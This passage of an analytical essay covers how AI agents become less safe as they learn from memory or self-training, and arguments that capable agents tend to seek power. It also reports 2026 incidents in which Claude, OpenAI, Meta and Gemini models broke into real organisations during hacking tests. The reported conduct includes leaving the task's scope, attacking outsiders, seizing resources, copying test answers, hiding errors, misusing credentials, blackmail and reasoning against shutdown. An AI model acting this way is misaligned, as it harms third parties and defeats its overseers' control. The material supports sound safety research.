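With stored memory, a single event can change an agent's behaviour by the next task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens to safety when agents improve themselves through experience. They treat an agent as four parts that can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). If θ stands for all four, τ for the record of what the agent did in a task and *r* for the feedback it received, an update function *f* produces the agent for the next task:

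θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

Designers choose *f* to maximize performance across many tasks. If the feedback doesn't cover safety, the agent can become less safe as it gets better at its job.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, and store summaries of the strategies that had helped. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with stored strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded. Its weights didn't change. The experiment only compared some memory with none, so it doesn't show whether putting any long technical text before the request would have had the same effect as these particular lessons.

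Another experiment tested whether a record of past success can mislead an agent. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. Leading models chose the action with the best record over the interests of the people affected in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the memory. In one case, the history favoured reassurance, and an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the experiment shows that a misleading record can steer these models, but not how often real records mislead them.

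They also let a simulated customer service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds and ran the same kind of safety check, with ten test requests, every ten rounds. Its results were stable until round 60, when they collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Ten requests in one scenario are weak evidence of how common this is, but they show that a check at round 50 could be out of date by round 60.

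Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They ran it for 200 steps, tested the model's safety every ten steps, and found a slow decline, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Regular testing is more likely to catch a slow decline than a sudden one, if someone has decided in advance how much decline is too much.

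Changes to a workflow can also look harmless. In one test, software searched for the sequence of steps that produced the best code and settled on making three attempts and choosing among the results. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the final step favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. The experiments on tools are weaker evidence about learning. Agents rarely noticed malicious code hidden in software from the internet, and the best model refused it only 7% of the time. An agent that never learned anything would presumably have this serious weakness too.

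Simple countermeasures helped somewhat. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to the agents of late 2026. But the refund agent's failure doesn't depend on a weak model, because an agent that learns from what earned good ratings will learn bad lessons when the ratings reward the wrong behavior.

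### What learning does to a threat

Learning after deployment makes harm more likely mainly because it weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A tester examines one version of a system, but after enough use, people rely on a different one. Dataset shift also makes old tests less relevant, but the tester can still run the same model on new cases. To retest an agent that keeps memories, the tester also needs a copy of its memory, which may differ from customer to customer.

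Outsiders can also steer a system that learns, as spammers with enough accounts can steer the filter. The number of people needed depends on the design. One ChatGPT user's thumbs-up barely affects a model trained on the clicks of millions, but if the clicks as a whole favor bad responses, the fault reaches every user. A single customer with an unreasonable demand spoiled the refund agent, but the damage stopped there because the agent did not share its memory with others. If it had, one customer could have affected every agent that used that memory.

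As with the thermostat that adjusted to its household, learning has less effect on the worst outcome: a cap on refunds would limit the loss whatever the refund agent learned. The exception is a system that learns to do something nobody thought it could do, because people may have given it access on the assumption that it couldn't. (An agent that rewrites its own code raises this problem more sharply.)

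Whether learning makes recovery harder depends on what the operator has kept. Deleting the stored strategies would return the coding agent to its original state, since its weights never changed, and OpenAI could go back to an earlier GPT-4o. A company with thousands of agents that have separate memories has no single earlier version to restore, and deleting every memory would also erase anything useful the agents had learned. Keeping dated copies of each memory would help, but the company would still have to work out when the trouble began.

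### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more useful rule than a ban on changes after release. A ban would keep test results valid for longer, but it would also have kept every hospital on the 2018 sepsis model. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency normally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, with a new submission if it needs to change. Since a December 2022 law, the FDA has been able to approve certain changes in advance, and a maker that keeps to the approved plan can make them without further permission.

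FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks the maker to describe each planned change, to explain how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update, and to assess the benefits and risks. The tests must have pass marks set beforehand. FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

One of the FDA's examples is an intensive care alarm that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the maker may do so if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the alarm catches, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

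Comparing each update with the original limits how far small losses can add up. Suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. If each update only had to come within two points of the previous one, five updates could lower the figure to 80% without failing a test. If each update is compared with the original instead, any that catches less than 88% fails. A rule like this would be well suited to catching the slow decline that Shao and colleagues saw in self-trained models.

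In a variation on the example, the retrained alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker must file a new submission before advertising this ability, because the approved plan contains no method for testing it. FDA also expects changes to stay within the device's intended use.

The agency will consider plans that let software update the model automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that makers limit what the updates can do. A maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of the device or a court order.

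Some makers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, which had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original. But Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a change plan. The researchers could not identify what was holding makers back. Regulators outside the US have also taken up the idea. IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The EU AI Act has a comparable exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

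The rule would be harder to apply to an agent with memory. FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, and nobody can list what an agent will write in its notes over the next year. An operator could instead limit what the notes can affect. The refund agent might remember customers' preferred language and past orders, for example, while its refund policy stayed in a file it could not edit. The operator could also rerun a standard set of requests before any new memory took effect, and compare the answers with the originally released agent's.

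Such a plan depends on its tests. OpenAI had tests for GPT-4o, and the flattering version passed them. The intensive care alarm is easier to judge, because hospital staff eventually find out whether the patient became unstable. To judge a chatbot that gives personal advice, OpenAI first had to recognise that it should measure flattery, and it added a test for this only after withdrawing the update.

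## The argument that open-ended goals are the dividing line

A cap on refunds limits the loss whatever the refund agent learns, unless the agent finds a way around the cap. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect capable agents to look for ways around such limits, because more freedom to act helps with almost any goal. If they are right, an agent can gain more access than its owner gave it, and the goals that lead it to do so belong near the top of any ranking of threats.

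### Many goals, the same means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect those goals from modification, avoid harm to themselves and acquire resources, though he allowed for exceptions. For example, neither a chess program nor a program that manages investments can do its job after a shutdown, and both could probably do it better with more computers. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which an agent assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

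This idea is called instrumental convergence. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the version that most later writers use. He claimed that some means raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

A goal with no finishing point seems to make this worse, because an agent told to maximize profit can always use more money and time. But an agent whose goal has a finishing point still has to keep running until it finishes, and if its owner hasn't restricted how it does the task, gaining extra access may be the quickest way to do that. Fixing broken tests is a task with an end, yet OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to do it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It.

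### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) formalizes part of the argument mathematically. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

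Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of four states: off, or on in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, and "off" gets the 4 in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time will avoid shutdown, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive. Most assignments have this result because the robot is on in three of the four states.

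The general theorem also works by rearranging rewards, shuffling the numbers of any reward function among the states in every possible way. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another set, the larger set is optimal under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the smaller one. Shutdown is a single outcome with no way out, so an optimal agent avoids it under at least half of the versions. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised that to at least three-quarters for a small example, and suggested that in the video game Pac-Man perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

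Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in a state *s*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state itself, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the "off" state is 1/2, the average of one random number, because the agent can't leave. If the agent can choose between staying where it is and moving to one other place for good, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

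The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward in the very long run, which is the closest thing in the mathematics to an open-ended goal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that cared only about its next step would be as likely to move towards fewer options as towards more.

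The assumption that every shuffled version of a reward function counts equally seems the most doubtful when applied to real systems. Developers choose goals deliberately, and nearly all possible reward functions are ones nobody would write. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that trained systems are rarely optimal. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also do not settle when an agent that preserves its own options would take options away from people.

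### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but disputes what Bostrom inferred from this. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent might likewise find power useful but have other aims that matter more to it. It might also pursue only a limited amount of power, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that showing AI would disempower humanity requires showing that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorem does this.

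Open-ended goals may help fill that gap. Thorstad describes a form of misalignment called "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable amount of its goal so highly that reaching it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. This is easy to imagine for an agent that maximizes profit, because more profit is always better. It is much harder to imagine for an agent that has to fix one bug, since it gains nothing from fixing the bug more than once, though it might still gain from making sure nobody interrupts the work. This difference is probably the best reason to put open-ended goals in their own category.

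Thorstad doubts that developers would build agents so badly misaligned. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives tumours to every living person to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it for sensible moral reasons. He also points out that the standard examples of systems learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests with them.

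GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a modern model understands what people mean by such an instruction, whereas the older thought experiments often assumed a machine would not. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do halfway through a long task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses an agent that understood its goal correctly and pursued it by blackmail, and in 2026 other agents broke into real companies' systems. Neither case is close to a bid for world power, but both show that an agent that understands its task can still advance it through steps its users never intended.

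### Carlsmith's six premises

The fullest version of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that give people significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
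- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model of the world is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining power over people, for example by getting more computers or preventing a shutdown.

AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith explicitly does not require planning to be open-ended. A system can qualify even if it has no objective until someone gives it a task, and even if it can't learn in use or modify itself. Long-term objectives make matters worse in his account, because an agent with them could behave well for years after release and seek power only when its chance of success was high enough. But his dividing line depends more on whether a system can plan and recognise that power would help than on whether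 its task ever ends.

He singles out power-seeking because it makes recovery harder. Radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it, as a capable agent seeking power would. Harm from a system that doesn't seek power is easier to limit, because the system has only the power people gave it and won't resist when they take it back. For example, neither the Patriot's software nor GPT-4o resisted repair once people understood the faults and acted.

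Carlsmith then estimates the probability of six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Here "misaligned" means that a system behaves in unintended ways because of a problem with its objectives, and an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Open Philanthropy later funded a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, who finished their own estimates in May 2023.

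| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | His running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
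| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable, and when he put low and high estimates into the same calculation, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. (He now works at Anthropic on the character of its Claude models, a move he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).)

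The reviewers of his draft disagreed far more than that. One reviewer, Thorstad, put the total at 0.00002%, mainly because he saw only a 0.1% chance that alignment would be so much harder. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about AI, put it above 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk is at least 5% but called that figure much too low. He expected society to respond so incompetently that even a fairly easy alignment problem could be fatal. Ben Garfinkel, at 0.4%, doubted the instrumental convergence thesis as Carlsmith stated it, and thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

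Soares and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, also objected to multiplying the probabilities of so many premises. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, and they may not fully imagine a world in which all the earlier premises have come true, so each extra premise tends to make the total too low. The superforecasters' results fit this objection, since their answers in the table multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of the gap may arise because the table shows medians, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

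The estimates for individual premises are more informative than the totals. The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the top three premises would all hold, 42% against 21%. So they were more worried than he was that people would have reason to build such systems and would find them hard to align. They disagreed with him mostly about what would happen next, and gave only a 5% chance that trillion-dollar damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people could recover from early failures.

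Carlsmith expects early failures, which he calls "warning shots", in weaker systems that people can still control. He doubts they would be enough. Penalizing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect, and a more capable system will be better at predicting which lies people will detect. Some companies would also continue despite the warnings. He compares the problem to climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, thought correction would be relatively easy if no system raced far ahead of the rest, because defenders would have capable AI too.

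In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Coding agents now plan and carry out long tasks, and companies compete to sell them, so the claims in the top two rows of the table look much more likely to be true than they did. If we treat both as certain and keep his other estimates, the product rises to about 10%.

### General ability without a general agent

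Companies might not need planning agents to get most of the benefits of AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that researchers had wrongly pictured advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, which can include developing new AI systems. Together the systems can do nearly anything, although no single one needs to. In an earlier talk, published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that agents were useful products of such a technology but not central to it.

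A laboratory looking for a cancer drug in this way might use one service to search the literature, another to propose compounds and another to design a trial, with people deciding which trials to run. None of the services would have the goal of curing cancer, so none would have a reason to give anyone tumours.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against a similar idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A "tool AI" only computes, for example by classifying or predicting, and a person approves and carries out every action. Branwen argued that such tools would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act on their own and learn how to learn. A tool that must wait for a person to approve each trade will lose money to an agent that trades immediately, so a market with both will tend to favour the agent.

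Products released since then support Branwen's claim about demand. By February 2025, enough agents were in use for *The AI Agent Index* (2025) to catalogue them. Only 19.4% of the indexed systems had a published safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reported external safety evaluations, so their makers were not waiting for the risks to be well understood.

Drexler was partly right about the form agents would take. Most are products that stop when they finish the task a customer gave them, and they exist alongside tools for translation, search and transcription. But a single general-purpose model often does all these jobs. Its instructions and permissions then separate one service from the next, and a developer can change them without building anything new.

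Carlsmith also points out that a planning agent can consist of many parts that are not agents. Suppose the laboratory connects its three services so that each one's output goes straight to the next, and the last one books the trial. The combined system makes and carries out plans, even though none of the services has changed. Dividing the work into services makes people safer only if someone checks what passes between the services.

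### Scoring a trading rule, a recommender and a coding agent

If open-endedness were the dividing line, a list of what makes something an agent should help us find it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) gives four characteristics, all matters of degree. They are underspecification (reaching a goal without being told how), directness of impact (affecting the world without a person in between), goal-directedness (acting as if pursuing a particular measurable objective), and long-term planning (making decisions that depend on one another over time).

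Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Both lists cover how much a system does without people. Chan and colleagues also ask whether the means are left open, which none of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four properties measures directly. But Chan and colleagues' list has no counterpart to efficacy, which depends partly on a system's surroundings, so a coding agent on an isolated test machine gets the same score as one connected to a hospital's live records.

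We can use Chan and colleagues' list to compare three systems. A trading rule sells a share whenever its price falls by 5% in a day. A recommender, trained to maximize the time people spend watching, chooses videos for a website. A coding agent is told to fix a bug, and can edit files and run programs. The scores are rough judgements.

| | Trading rule | Recommender | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
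| Underspecification | None | Medium | High |
| Directness of impact | High | Medium, since viewers choose what to watch | High, if nobody reviews its changes |
| Goal-directedness | Low | High | High |
| Long-term planning | None | Low | High |

The trading rule barely counts as an agent, but it could still lose a fortune. If thousands of accounts run the same rule, each sale pushes the price down and may set off more sales. The danger comes from the rule's access, speed and number of copies, and the list covers only some of these.

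The recommender is the only one of the three whose goal has no finishing point, because there is always more watching time to gain. It could do real harm by promoting whatever keeps people watching, but it can only rank videos, so it can't acquire computers or prevent a shutdown. The coding agent's task ends when the bug is fixed. Yet if it lacks permission to change a file, it may look for a password that gives it access, and it has the tools to use one.

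A regulator who ranked systems by whether their goals ever end would therefore put the recommender above the coding agent, which seems wrong for the threat that Omohundro and Carlsmith describe. Open means are a more useful warning sign than open-ended goals, and they matter most in a system that can plan and has enough access to carry out its plans. A goal that ends still helps, because it limits how long the agent runs and how much it can gain from breaking a rule.

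### Losing influence without a power-seeking system

People could also lose control without any system trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the systems that run society until the loss became an existential catastrophe. This would only require current trends and incentives to continue.

People have influence partly because they are needed. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience has to give some weight to what they want. If software does most of the work and most of the policing, the government can ignore them more safely. This can happen without any official planning it, as when a ministry automates its analysts because the software is cheaper, or a bank automates its loan officers because its rivals have. Each system might do a bounded task well,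 like one of Drexler's services.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats open-ended goals, or even power-seeking, as the line between dangerous and ordinary AI. Carlsmith left such scenarios out of his estimate. He generally finds it hard to see why, without power-seeking, people would fail to notice and correct a problem before it reached an existential scale. That seems right about a faulty product, which its maker can withdraw. It is less convincing when nothing is faulty and any organisation that keeps people in charge loses business to those that don't. Carlsmith's own comparison with climate change suggests that people can watch a problem grow for decades without solving it.

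*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that accounts of this kind assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. But progress in AI depends on chip factories, power grids and courts that enforce contracts. If institutions decayed badly enough, that progress might stop too. The result could still be terrible. Kasirzadeh's separate 2025 account, which the same paper examines, describes AI eroding economic and political systems until they are more likely to collapse. But a collapse would need different precautions from a thriving economy that has stopped serving people.

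The two threats could also strengthen each other. Ben Levinstein, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would voluntarily hand power to AI systems. An agent that sought power would face far fewer obstacles in a society that had already automated its ministries and banks.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to rank because there is so little evidence about how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection, along with regulation and international coordination. Permission limits on individual agents would do little to prevent it, since every agent could stay within its limits while people's influence shrank. A government watching for it would need other measures, such as the share of software decisions on loans, job applications and benefit claims that a person can still overturn, and how often anyone does.

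## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Omohundro and Carlsmith were mostly predicting when they described agents that gain extra resources and permissions while pursuing a goal. In 2026, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. The agents were trying to finish a task, and none is known to have tried to gain lasting power.

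### Four Claude models and the wrong targets

Developers test how well a new model can hack so that they know which safeguards it needs. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret, called the flag, from a target machine. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records of such exercises and found four incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real organisations. It analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September.

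An outside company, Irregular, had built all four exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What happened to its task | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did to outsiders |
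|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not quit | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of a machine and read one person's details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that used the public internet | A simulated internet | Published malicious code that 15 systems installed, then entered a security firm's database |
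| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A sealed replica of the internet | Broke into one system and downloaded files |

Mythos 5 went the furthest, looking for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could open an account its plan required. The money was useful only as a means of reaching the flag, so this is a small example of instrumental convergence.

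The damage was limited, partly by luck. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the malicious code belonged to security firms, which install new software to inspect it. The public library where Mythos 5 published the code removed it within an hour.

Some of the intrusions went unnoticed for months. The Opus 4.6 run took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found the other three on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. It notified the affected organisations three days later. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic had begun looking only because OpenAI had just announced a breach of its own.

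### The cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google

In July 2026 two OpenAI models were taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. They got out by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, not through a configuration mistake, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such incidents, says the intrusion lasted about five days and that the models were looking for the answers to the test. They seem to have targeted Hugging Face because it might have the real answers, not because they mistook a real company for a simulated one. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

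The Australian government waited longer, twelve weeks, to hear about another case. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), and opened files that were not public, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI notified the government on 10 September. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

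The Medicare breach did little known harm, but it may be the more worrying of the two incidents because OpenAI's model entered a restricted system while working on a health research task, which didn't involve attacking anything. Anthropic thinks its own models' behaviour is unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

In September OpenAI published six cases of misbehaving agents. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the cases involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online. OpenAI added four more in October, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

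Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. Irregular mistakenly gave a Meta model, Muse Spark, internet access during a test, and the model exploited a security flaw to break into another company's systems. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August and promised a full account, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies in May, again during an exercise run by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information and that, according to Google, it ended each intrusion after working out that the company was real. Google learned of the breaches at the end of July and did not think it needed to make them public, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Google confirmed them in September, when the Wall Street Journal was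 about to publish the story.

### A task with an end and no limits on the means

Learning after deployment explains little about the Claude incidents. A capture-the-flag exercise tests a fixed version of a model, so Claude's weights did not change during each run. Anthropic also describes no case of Claude altering its own code.

However, a model's earlier actions did affect its later ones. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 40% of the time when three other steps came in between, and never without a reminder. This influence could loosely be called learning, but it would disappear in a new run.

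Changes to the weights probably mattered more at OpenAI. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools did not work, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one case an agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out, and training rewarded it for success. Although this learning happened before the models were released, the fault is much like that of the refund agent that learned from a high rating, because in both cases the feedback measured success but not how the agent achieved it.

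Some of OpenAI's agents, working in separate test environments, also changed other agents' behaviour by leaving messages in shared storage. This did not change any weights, and it does not amount to an agent rewriting itself.

The goals were bounded, since a capture-the-flag exercise ends when the agent finds the flag. But Anthropic had left the means open, and the agents looked for the flag in places nobody had intended.

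An end point also does little to limit an agent that can't reach it. The research model's target no longer existed, and Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable. Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it kept working between attempts until its budget ran out. An impossible task with no way to quit can keep an agent running much as an unbounded goal would.

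Anthropic tested a remedy on the research model by replaying the run with new instructions that let the model end the task if its environment had failed, provided it gave a valid reason. When the replay began at the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay began later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to quit therefore seems to work best before the agent starts looking for alternatives.

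The kind of automation mattered in these incidents. Suppose Irregular had made the same mistake with an ordinary vulnerability scanner, a program that checks a list of machines for known weaknesses and reports what it finds. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to that of its fictional target. A scanner with the wrong address on its list might have probed the same company, but it would then have listed any weaknesses and gone to the next machine, without downloading the user records to look for a flag. When the research model's target shut down, the model began searching nearby addresses, whereas a scanner would have recorded an error.

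Programs that follow fixed rules can also break into computers. In 1988 the Morris worm spread to thousands of machines by copying itself from one to another. But its author had written the instructions for doing so, while nobody had written the steps that Claude took. Irregular could have checked what the scanner would contact by reading its list of addresses beforehand. For Claude, the only reliable limit was the network connection, which Irregular had got wrong.

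### Whether the models were simply mistaken

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for it to treat what it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest at the time, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

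By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had used a method called resampling: they return to a chosen point in the record of a run, edit what the model has seen, and let the model continue from there many times. This shows whether different evidence would have led to different actions, which they couldn't learn from reading the original record.

Researchers replayed Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing malicious code, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original plan in every replay only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish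 the code in 22% of replays.

The model also seems to have interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the run, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found a milder form in the research model.

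That model's decision to stop was weak evidence of good behaviour, because it could not be relied on to stop. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in longer replays.

Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming that the organisers had arranged it. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the site from 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read from the site. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Instructions listing what the agent could touch might therefore have prevented this incident, even with the internet connected.

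These percentages depend partly on other AI models that Anthropic used to grade the answers, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that a false statement in the instructions does not fully explain what happened.

Anthropic did not find a single cause in training, but it regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version on exercises that included impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without these exercises. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Later experiments suggested that the exercises reduce biased reasoning and do not make models noticeably lazier.

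Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't predict how often this would happen in normal use. In Anthropic's July review, only six of 141,006 real test runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Most of those runs presumably never gave Claude both an open connection and a task it could not finish.

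### An experiment that changed the goal

The Claude runs all had much the same goal, so the intrusions provide little evidence about how much the goal itself matters. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) varied the goal. It gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. Each model could learn from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

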